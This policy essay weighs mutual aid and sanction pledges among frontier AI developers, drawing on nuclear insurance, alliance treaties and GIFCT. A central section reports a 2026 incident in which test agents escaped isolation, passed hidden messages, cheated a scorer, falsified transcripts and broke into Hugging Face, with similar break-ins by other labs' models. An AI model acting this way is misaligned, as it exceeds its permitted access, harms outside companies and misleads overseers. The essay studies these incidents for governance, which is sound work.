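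In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. Both studies rely on emissions that companies reported themselves, so the results could be misleading if members reported more honestly than others. But neither study provides evidence that the promise alone made members cleaner.

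Companies with poor records may have joined the programme because they could display its logo and share in the reputation that cleaner companies had earned, without having to improve. A developers' pledge would attract careless companies for the same reason if signing it impressed customers and regulators and breaking it carried no penalty. The White House Accord sets no penalty, so it is open to this kind of free-riding.

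Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care with the American nuclear operators' scheme for inspecting one another, which people generally consider more successful. They suggest the nuclear scheme may work better because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. The chemical association began requiring outside certification of its members' management systems in the mid-2000s, after the period both pollution studies cover.

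## Moral hazard when help is promised

Responsible Care achieved little because companies could sign it without changing anything. An aid pledge, in which developers promise to help contain one another's incidents, could make them less careful even if every member kept its promise. A developer that expects help has less to lose from an incident, so it may spend less on preventing one.

### When a precaution stops paying

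Suppose an incident would cost a developer *L*. A precaution costs *k* and reduces the chance of the incident by *p*. If the other members would cover a share *a* of the loss, the developer bears only (1 − *a*) × *L* itself, and the precaution pays for itself when

*p* × (1 − *a*) × *L* > *k*

A hypothetical developer would lose $10 billion if one of its models escaped. For $300 million, it could keep the model on isolated computers, which would cut the chance of an escape by 4 percentage points. Without help, isolation saves it an average of 0.04 × $10 billion = $400 million, so it pays for isolation. If the other members promise to cover 40 per cent of the loss, the saving falls to 0.04 × 0.6 × $10 billion = $240 million, and the developer does better by taking the risk. The same is true of any promise to cover more than 25 per cent.

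Isolation would still save the members $400 million between them, more than it costs. But $160 million of that saving now goes to the other companies, which don't control the developer's budget.

The promise gives the developer a reason to drop only precautions that cost between $240 million and $400 million, which were worth having before the promise, but not by much. The developer would still keep an equally effective precaution that cost $50 million, and would not have bought one that cost $500 million even without the promise.

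The size of *a* depends on what kind of help the members offer. They can lend engineers and computing power, but they can't restore a company's reputation. Suppose $7 billion of the $10 billion loss is lost business, and the other members cover half of the remaining $3 billion. Then *a* is only 15 per cent, and the developer keeps its model isolated. A promise of money is more dangerous than a promise of engineers because money can also make up for lost business.

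Developers may also expect government help. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses "charity hazard", the carelessness that comes from expecting a public bailout or free emergency services. If the developer in the example already expects the government to cover 20 per cent of its loss, it will drop the precaution once its rivals promise to cover more than a further 5 per cent.

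### What the help is worth

Developers still have good reasons to promise help. If an escaped model is copying itself, companies that search their systems together may stop it sooner. A developer that expects help also has more reason to report trouble early. And outsiders benefit from a quick response, whoever caused the problem.

Prearranged help can reach the public quickly, as it did after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurers had money ready for their living expenses. The insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

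To compare these benefits with the moral hazard, suppose the developer can reduce the model's chance of escaping from 10 per cent to 6 per cent by isolating it. An escape would also cost outsiders $20 billion, and help from the other members would reduce everyone's losses by 40 per cent.

| | Chance of an escape | Outsiders' loss if it happens | Outsiders' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, model isolated | 6% | $20 billion | $1.2 billion |
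| Pledge, isolation dropped | 10% | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Pledge, isolation kept | 6% | $12 billion | $0.72 billion |

With these numbers, the extra escapes exactly cancel the benefit of faster containment. If the help were more effective, outsiders would gain from the pledge even if the developer became careless. But they would gain much more if members could offer help without making the developer less careful.

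### Emboldened allies

Countries have the same problem with their allies. Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes a tension between the fear of abandonment, when an ally fails to help, and the fear of entrapment, when an ally drags a country into a conflict it does not want. A country that promises firm support calms its ally's fear of abandonment but makes its own entrapment more likely.

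Under an aid pledge, a developer whose model has escaped would fear that its rivals will withhold help. The rivals would fear spending weeks cleaning up after a company that took a risk because it was counting on them. Snyder finds this dilemma more severe among several great powers, as in Europe from 1904 to 1914, than when two powers dominate. Frontier developers look more like Europe before 1914, since there are several strong companies and each could find other partners.

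In *Constructing International Security*, Benson studies how governments write treaties to limit this danger, examining 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to a member. In 74, the parties promised to defend an ally whatever happened. In 139, they promised help only if somebody outside the alliance started the conflict. The other 46 were ambiguous and did not automatically oblige anyone to fight. So in more than 70 per cent of these alliances, governments kept some way to avoid fighting for an ally that had caused the conflict.

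The American treaty with the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan shows how this works. In 1954 Communist forces shelled Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island just off the mainland. The United States wanted to deter an invasion but worried that the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, might provoke a war and pull the Americans in. Both sides were already skirmishing in the area, so Washington would have found it hard to tell who had started a fight.

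The treaty therefore covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but mentioned Quemoy and the other offshore islands only as "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". In secret notes, the United States told the Nationalists that it would decide for itself whether to help them. Meanwhile, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, spoke publicly of using nuclear weapons against Communist China. They wanted its leaders to expect American help for Chiang, even though they wanted Chiang himself to doubt that it would come.

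In Benson's theory, defenders worry most about moral hazard when they are powerful, care less about their ally's security, disagree with the ally about how to settle its disputes, and cannot easily tell who started a fight. Most of this applies to frontier developers, which are powerful, would often welcome a competitor's decline, and can't see inside one another's laboratories.

Benson's count shows that governments write treaties as if they expect moral hazard, but it does not show that unconditional promises make allies reckless. Johnson and Leeds found that countries became no more likely to attack others after joining a defence pact. The conditions in most treaties may be restraining allies, or the danger may be smaller than governments think.

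Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2014), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, accept that allies do not bear the full consequences of actions that may lead to war, but argue that this can help deterrence. An ally that feels safe is more willing to resist, so an enemy has more reason to leave it alone. This argument doesn't apply to an aid pledge, because a developer's boldness doesn't deter accidents.

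Developers could copy the ambiguous treaties by leaving it uncertain whether they would help. In the example, the developer keeps its model isolated as long as it thinks the chance of receiving the promised 40 per cent is below 62.5 per cent. But to keep its estimate that low, members would have to withhold help in more than a third of incidents, which would harm the public. Making help conditional on care works better, because a careful developer can then be sure of receiving it.

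### How nuclear operators share the bill

American nuclear operators share the cost of one another's accidents and inspect one another's plants. The cost-sharing comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped each operator's liability to the public for an accident to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Congress has extended the act to the end of 2065.

Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, the operators of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations limits this retrospective charge to $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, and to $24,714,000 in any one year. The NRC set these amounts in 2023, raising the per-accident limit from about $131 million to keep up with inflation. With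 95 reactors in the pool, the charge can raise about $15 billion. A court can add a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, and after that Congress has to decide whether to provide more.

On its own, this arrangement should create a great deal of moral hazard. Suppose an accident costs the public $10 billion. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors owe $100 million per reactor. A company that owns only the reactor that failed pays 1 per cent of the public's losses, the same as a careful company with one reactor elsewhere. In the inequality, *a* is 99 per cent for this part of the loss. The company would still have to clean up the site and might lose the reactor.

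The charge also gives every other operator a reason to care about the worst-run plant, because each would have to help pay for an accident there. Congress introduced the charge in 1975, but Trout points out that operators set up no effective body to inspect one another until after the Three Mile Island accident four years later. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks the accident made operators realise that they were "the effective insurers of each other".

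The retrospective charge is probably only part of the explanation. According to the NRC, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, well within the first layer's $140 million at the time, so no other operator had to contribute. The other operators still lost public trust after the accident, and stricter regulation and opposition to nuclear power followed.

#### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

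In 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread good practice. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of INPO. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with helping to transform them. The book's title refers to the operators' discovery that a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

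INPO inspects plants, grades them and recommends improvements, relying mostly on peer pressure. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives meet behind closed doors each year and see their companies' performance ranked from best to worst. An executive whose company ranks near the bottom has to face colleagues who know that their own businesses depend on that company improving.

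Insurance gives INPO more power over operators than peer pressure alone would. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. The only seller of this insurance is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the operators own. Trout notes that NEIL accepts only members of INPO and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. An operator could leave INPO in principle, but would then struggle to meet the conditions of its licence.

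The regulator helps when peer pressure fails. Trout, citing Rees's book, describes how INPO gave the NRC damaging information about one company, which led to the removal of the company's chief executive and chief operating officer.

The same closeness can protect the industry at the public's expense, because companies that depend on one another's reputations have a reason to hide problems as well as fix them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence of poor practices at both companies began to emerge. They abruptly settled, and Trout reports that other plant owners had pressed them to do so to avoid further bad publicity.

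Rees's publisher calls the results a "surprising success" for self-regulation. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine. The history is better evidence for combining shared costs, inspections, compulsory insurance and a strong regulator than for any one of them alone.

### Could AI developers copy it?

Trout thinks AI developers could copy much of this, though only with a push from government. Trout works for a company that insures AI products and so has an interest in this conclusion, but takes the opposing evidence seriously. Trout asks when insurance reduces harm overall, given that insured people have less reason to be careful. That depends on whether the insurer does enough to offset the effect by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover the worst.

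Some insurers manage to reduce moral hazard. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to let an insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount, and then became 30 per cent safer still. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to make companies less careful, but insurance against rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to make them more careful. Trout suggests that insurers work harder to prevent disasters because a single claim could be too large for them to wait and learn from their losses.

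Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance for the few most advanced developers, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need perhaps $2 billion or more in cover, including for dangers that insurers usually exclude, such as biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer couldn't use its own insurance subsidiary to meet the requirement, because the subsidiary would have little reason to question its parent's decisions.

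Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell policies this large. Trout hopes the developers would then form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did with NEIL. They would elect its board and could lend it engineers who understand the risks. If they failed to cooperate, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. Trout prefers a mutual because its members pay for one another's accidents, know the business and can pressure careless members.

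The history of nuclear insurance offers only modest support for this preference. Operators already had liability insurance from a specialist company owned by insurers when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better, but acknowledges that nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without the earlier insurer.

A group of five developers would also have stronger incentives than 95 reactors, both to be careless and to check on each other. If the five shared a $10 billion loss equally, the company that caused it would pay $2 billion and avoid the other 80 per cent. That is far above the 25 per cent at which the developer in the example becomes careless. But each of the other four would also pay $2 billion, 20 times what an uninvolved reactor would owe, so they would have much more reason to insist on inspections.

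It is less certain whether AI developers would accept inspections from one another. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so an executive could admit a problem to other utilities without losing customers to them. AI developers sell to the same customers, and if a ranking like INPO's leaked, competitors could use it to win sales.

The technology is also harder to insure. Insurers have no large catastrophe caused by AI developers from which to estimate the odds, and they may learn little about a new model from an inspection done a year earlier. Trout accepts that pricing each company's risk would be difficult, but notes that insurers can also require particular safeguards. Many cyber insurers, for example, won't cover a company that lets staff log in with only a password. A group of developers could similarly set rules for isolating models, even if it didn't know the exact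 chance of an escape.

Insurers can also cut their costs without making anyone safer. Trout warns that a liability insurer may help a client hide evidence of carelessness if that is cheaper than preventing accidents. Members of an aid pledge would face a similar temptation if they had to pay for one another's incidents, so whoever investigates an incident shouldn't work for any member.

### Terms that keep members careful

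Developers who want an aid pledge without the moral hazard can make help depend on an audit, ask for repayment, and leave each member to bear part of its own loss. The example shows roughly how strong each term would have to be.

#### Help that depends on an audit

Suppose the members cover 40 per cent of a developer's loss only if an auditor has confirmed that it isolated its model. Isolation still saves the developer an average of $400 million by making an escape less likely. It also secures $4 billion of help in the 6 per cent of cases where the model escapes anyway, which is worth another $240 million on average. Isolation is therefore worth $640 million to the developer, compared with $400 million if there were no pledge. Conditional help thus gives the developer more reason to be careful, whereas unconditional help would give it less.

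The audit doesn't need to be very good. Even if the developer thought it had an 80 per cent chance of fooling the auditor, isolation would be worth $320 million, slightly more than isolation costs. Auditors would have to check before an incident, though, because a developer in trouble might alter its records.

Nobody would believe a threat to withhold help in an emergency, because if a careless company's model were spreading across the internet, its rivals would try to stop it for their own sake. The members could solve this by helping everyone immediately and later billing any developer that had failed its audit. A careless developer that had to repay the full cost of the help would have the same reason to isolate its model as if the others had refused to help.

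#### Repayment

Members could also ask every developer that receives help to repay part of it, whether or not the developer was careful. In the example, where help is worth $4 billion, a developer that must repay more than $1.5 billion will keep the precaution even without an audit. But if repayment is too expensive, developers will delay asking for help, so a discount for prompt reporting would be useful here too.

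Developers would need a way to collect the money. The nuclear rules offer a model, though they secure what operators owe a common pool, not what they owe each other. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each operator must show every year that it could pay its retrospective charge, for example with a bank's letter of credit, government securities held in escrow or proof of enough cash. If it doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property. An operator that can afford to reimburse the NRC but doesn't within 120 days faces a 30-day suspension of its licence, and may eventually lose it.

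AI developers have no such licence to lose. The independent body that holds their deposits could take repayment from them, or the members could require a letter of credit large enough to cover the promised help.

#### A loss that each member keeps

Car insurers usually leave drivers to pay the first part of any claim. The pledge could likewise leave a developer to pay the first part of its own loss, and the inequality shows how large that part must be. Without an audit or repayment, it must be greater than *k* / *p*, which is $300 million / 0.04 = $7.5 billion. The other developers could then cover less than a quarter of a $10 billion loss.

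The members could make each developer bear either the first $7.5 billion of any loss or 75 per cent of the whole loss. With a fixed amount, the developer would pay for small incidents itself but would have little reason to limit the damage once its losses passed $7.5 billion. It would always save money by containing an incident sooner if it bore a percentage, but the other members would then have to contribute to every minor incident. Making the developer bear a fixed amount and then a percentage of the rest would largely avoid both problems.

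A loss that a developer can't pay won't influence it much. Trout judged in 2025 that the largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion liability, while many AI start-ups would go bankrupt. A company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so isolating its model saves it at most $200 million on average. It would skip that $300 million precaution even if nobody had promised to help.

Such a company has to bear the cost before anything goes wrong. If the example's figures are for one year, the members could charge it at least $100 million more in annual dues when its model is not isolated, which would make isolation cheaper. NEIL similarly bases premiums on INPO's inspections, and the operator pays them whether or not it ever has an accident.

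## What changes when the threat is an AI model

An AI model can break into other people's computers without anyone sending it, whereas an army goes where its government sends it and a reactor that melts down stays where it is. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Nobody had told them to do it, and OpenAI took a week to find out.

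### How a model differs from an army

Article 5 is meant to influence governments, which can weigh the consequences they would face for an attack. A fine on OpenAI wouldn't deter OpenAI's models, so a developers' pledge would have to influence the managers who decide how securely to run a test and when to stop it.

The agents did respond to one kind of threat, disqualification from their test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they expected an automated scorer to disqualify them if it saw that they had cheated. They cheated anyway, looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)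 describes one agent that paused over this until another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

Models can also move faster than armies, which take weeks to assemble and are visible to satellites as they do. OpenAI found that its agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In 2001, NATO's Council took almost a day just to agree that Article 5 might apply.

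It is usually clear which country's tanks have crossed a border, but an AI developer may not know that its own model has broken into another company's systems. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three more days passed before OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own software. Records of what an agent did may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

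A government that gives in can order its troops home, but a developer can't undo what its model has left behind just by switching the model off. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found access keys that the earlier agents had left on an internal server and used them to retake control of the server. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in one incident, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 outside systems ran it.

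### Where the model runs

Who holds a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, mostly determines whether its developer can recall it and how rivals could help. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

| | Served from the developer's computers | Weights are public | Used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer recall it? | Yes, by cutting off access | No | Yes, unless a copy has escaped |
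| Warnings from rivals | Useful, since a banned user may move to another model | Useful mainly to possible victims | Possible only once somebody outside sees signs of trouble |
| Blocked access | Rivals can refuse the same users | Hosts can remove the download, but copies remain | Rivals can protect their own systems once they know what to look for |
| Computing power | Can serve customers while the model is off | Can find and fix the flaws it might exploit | Can help to analyse records |
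| Staff | Seldom needed | Can help victims | Can help to investigate, if the developer lets them in |

A developer can recall a served model fairly easily. According to a notice reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after releasing them, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

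Such a long interruption would be much harder to accept for a model that hospitals and banks relied on, and its developer would hesitate to switch it off. Rivals could make this decision easier by promising to serve its customers during the shutdown. They would profit from doing so, and the developer might fear losing those customers permanently, so the pledge could require rivals to charge only their costs and to offer no long contracts.

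Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't recall the copies, even if it gives in to sanctions. Sanctions might still discourage its next release. Members of a sanction pledge must therefore act before the developer publishes the weights, because afterwards they can only provide aid. This case may soon matter more, because OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities that its agents showed in July. A pledge among the leading companies wouldn't bind other developers who release such models.

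A model that a company uses only internally is the easiest to recall, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to notice. Rivals may not know it exists, so they cannot help until something goes wrong outside the company. The Hugging Face intrusion was mostly a case of this kind.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion unfolded

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models were capable of, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They obtained some private data and passwords and copied four of the company's private code repositories.

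The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get round the block on internet access |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that somebody has taken over an internal server, and takes it offline |
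| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | A third alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
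| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the family of models chiefly responsible and locked away their weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |

METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected or contained the intrusion, so no independent party appears to have confirmed these dates. They are believable because they reflect badly on OpenAI, which had more than six weeks between the first sighting in May and the attack, and two weeks after the alert of 27 June.

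The people who saw the signs did not all talk to one another. One team had noticed the agents' messages in May, and the responders on 27 June had linked the activity to the test. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders handling the July incident did not know the messages existed or what they meant. The leaders fixed the faults they had found and let the tests continue.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) had described this kind of failure in April, after testing eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases. They found that such criteria work only if people have defined what they are looking for and have the data to detect it. OpenAI had the data but no rule that counted agents secretly passing messages as an incident. It has since begun to write one.

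OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That would probably have been enough time for OpenAI to stop the test, but very little for several companies to agree on a joint response, so a pledge can't replace a developer's own monitoring.

#### A trigger tied to release would have missed it

The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and only a few of its staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy, played a smaller part, in a test version with reduced safeguards. A pledge to respond when a rival released a dangerous model would therefore not have applied.

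Testing a model can be dangerous, though developers tend to treat it as the safe stage before a risky release. Testers often remove safeguards on purpose and give the model a task that rewards breaking into systems. The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed also happened during tests. A pledge that required more testing without setting rules for how to run the tests could therefore make such incidents more frequent.

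One useful rule would be to check that each task is possible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved, and to check before every test that the model is cut off from the internet. An auditor could verify both checks fairly easily, so they are good candidates for promises that a sanction pledge would enforce.

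### What the companies and governments did

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It stopped the test, rebuilt the systems the agents had compromised and brought in the security company CrowdStrike. On 29 July it found and shut down another version of the model that it had missed. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

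OpenAI has also changed its rules for alarms. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about a model's behaviour is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test went on because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

Anthropic responded as an aid pledge might have required. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began searching its own test records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found the three break-ins that it disclosed on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic also paused its riskier training for several weeks, and later used the details OpenAI had published to build a simulation for its own models.

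Meta's disclosure followed on 5 August. Its model, Muse Spark 1.1, had been released in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular, the firm running the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models broke out, and its spokesperson called the problem the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's confirmation came later. Willison (2026) relays a report that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular.

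At least three of the leading developers had the same kind of failure through a single contractor, and for months none of them knew. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Meta made its own announcement nine days later. The companies seem to have found out mainly because they happened to share a supplier. If each member had to search its own records whenever another reported an incident, the news would spread more reliably, and the search would cost each company much less than an intrusion.

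Governments mostly asked questions. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that called these cases the first publicly confirmed instances of frontier models attacking real people and companies on their own. Mascellino links these disclosures to the White House Accord's line about models that break into other systems.

METR has proposed a more regular process, in which companies would log incidents where agents clearly violate their developers' intentions and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more across the major companies.

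### What each pledge would have required

A defence pledge would not have required anyone to help Hugging Face, which isn't a frontier developer and so would not have been a member. If it had been a member, the others would have owed it help from 16 July. They would have included OpenAI, which would have spent four days helping the victim of its own agents.

The members might still want the pledge to cover companies like Hugging Face, because most members depend on such suppliers. The agents also misused a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and an account at another firm. But members would have to act more often if the pledge protected more companies.

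#### The sanction pledge

Under a sanction pledge, an investigator would probably have looked hardest at two decisions. On 27 June, staff let the test continue after an alert. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that somebody had taken over an internal server. Neither decision would have broken the pledge unless it included a promise to stop testing in such cases.

Developers could promise that when a model gets past its isolation, they will stop the test until they can explain how and have closed the gap. The promise would apply to every model, released or not, and would have taken effect before anybody at Hugging Face was harmed.

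Penalising a developer for failing to stop a test, rather than for any harm that results, also allows a much smaller penalty. Suppose stopping a test costs the developer $50 million, while continuing carries a 1 per cent chance that the model harms an outsider, which would cost the developer $1 billion. Continuing costs only $10 million on average, so the developer continues. If the other members penalise it only when harm occurs, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion to make stopping the better choice. If they penalise the failure to stop, and would discover it half the time, the penalty only has to exceed $80 million.

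Another reason to leave the verdict on a breach to an independent body is that the other signatories may have had similar breaches themselves. Four of the five model developers that signed the White House Accord have now disclosed incidents of this kind. If the signatories had judged OpenAI in July, the judges would have included Anthropic, Google and Meta, which did not yet know that their own models had broken into other companies. They might have been harsh while they still believed that it couldn't happen to them, or lenient once they found out that it had.

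Penalties could also make a company less willing to let in outside investigators. METR's team knew that a severe report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. If a report could cost OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars, the pressure on both the company and the investigators would be far greater.

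#### The aid pledge

An aid pledge fits the incident best. It would have required OpenAI to notify the other members by 20 July, when it made the connection, and perhaps as early as 5 July. The others would have had to search their own systems and test records and help Hugging Face if it asked.

Other developers could not have done much to stop the attack, which was over by 13 July. Their help would have been more valuable in the investigation. Three people from METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to study, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running models.

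Rivals could have supplied more computing power and some of their own models to do the reading at little expense. The investigators could then also have checked their findings against those of models that OpenAI had not trained.

OpenAI would probably have refused to let a rival's staff read the transcripts, though. Even METR could publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, because OpenAI considered the reasoning valuable intellectual property. The pledge could require rivals to pay for independent investigators and lend them computers, without giving the rivals' own employees access to the transcripts.

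### A joint response that rivals already use

Social media companies already run something like an aid pledge. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. After a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, its members created the Content Incident Protocol, a procedure for stopping such videos from spreading.

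GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* sets four conditions, and an event has to meet all of them:

- It is a real terrorist, violent extremist or mass-violence attack.
- The attacker or an accomplice has live-streamed or recorded it.
- The video shows murder or attempted murder.
- The video is spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it will inevitably reach them.

This is a good trigger because people can check each condition by watching the video and looking at where it has appeared. No single company can activate the protocol. Once GIFCT's board activates it, members add hashes of the video to a shared database. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets another company recognise a copy without receiving the video or any user's data.

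#### How often and how fast

GIFCT activated the protocol nine times between October 2019 and May 2025, then replaced it with a similar procedure, the Perpetrator Content Incident. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* and GIFCT (2026) together list 11 uses of the new procedure from December 2025 to October 2026, more than in the previous six years. The companies therefore get regular practice, which military allies rarely get.

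The shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022 began at about 2:30 p.m., and GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m. Over the next 26 hours or so, members shared hashes of about 870 visually distinct images and videos. They were well prepared because they had rehearsed an activation with outside experts only four days earlier, according to GIFCT (2022).

Even this was slow compared with the video. Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022) reports that the gunman's live stream lasted only about two minutes, but people had time to copy it. GIFCT doesn't always respond as quickly as it did after Buffalo. GIFCT (2026) reports that it activated the new procedure at 11:18 the morning after an attack in San Diego on 18 May 2026. A board that needs hours to decide can help clean up after an escaped model, but it would be too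 slow to stop one that spreads as fast as OpenAI's agents did.

#### Where it falls short

The protocol commits members to very little. A hash doesn't remove content from any platform, and each company that finds a match decides for itself what to do, much as each NATO ally takes the action it deems necessary. Members can also leave. X (formerly Twitter), a founding member, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

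Companies outside the group weaken the response too. In the Buffalo case, people used members' platforms to post links to copies of the video hosted on other sites. GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022) reports that members could not yet share hashes of such links, although GIFCT had announced the feature the year before. Public weights would create the same difficulty for AI developers, on a larger scale.

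It is also hard to tell how much good the protocol does. The 870 items show how many versions of the material people tried to spread but, as GIFCT points out, not how many people saw it. The record is decent evidence that competitors can alert one another within hours, but much weaker evidence that the alerts reduce harm.

#### What developers could borrow

Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, so at least one frontier developer already knows how its shared database works. Developers could build a similar one for the traces that intruders leave behind, such as server names and stolen passwords. When OpenAI called Hugging Face on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had found that name by 16 July and put it in a shared database, OpenAI might have recognised it that day. That would have been too late for Hugging Face, but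 the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, and OpenAI could have stopped them sooner.

Sharing is easier for social media companies because a terrorist's video doesn't incriminate any of them. A match in the developers' database might reveal that a member's own model was the intruder, which would give that member a reason not to take part in the database. Sharing hashes could help, because a company could privately compare them with its own records, discover a match before its rivals did, and report it promptly to earn a lower penalty.

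GIFCT has also learned not to rely on a single narrow trigger. In 2025 its members told one another about 113 violent incidents and activated some level of response to 14. Two of those responses involved sharing hashes of an attacker's video. Most of the others were lower-level alerts. The current version of these alerts, the Incident Advisory, is meant for events that nobody yet understands. Developers would need something similar for situations like the one on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could see that its agents were doing something odd but could not tell where it would lead.

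## Whether rivals can lawfully bind themselves

International law lets governments promise to defend one another and to cut off trade with a country that breaks the peace, but competing companies have much less freedom. If they agree to hold back a product or stop dealing with a rival, they may be breaking the law, even if they do so to protect the public.

Most frontier developers are American, so the main obstacle is US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains trade a little, since a mill that promises its flour to one baker can't sell it to another. Courts therefore use two tests to decide which agreements are illegal. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their benefits. Courts judge most others by the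 rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

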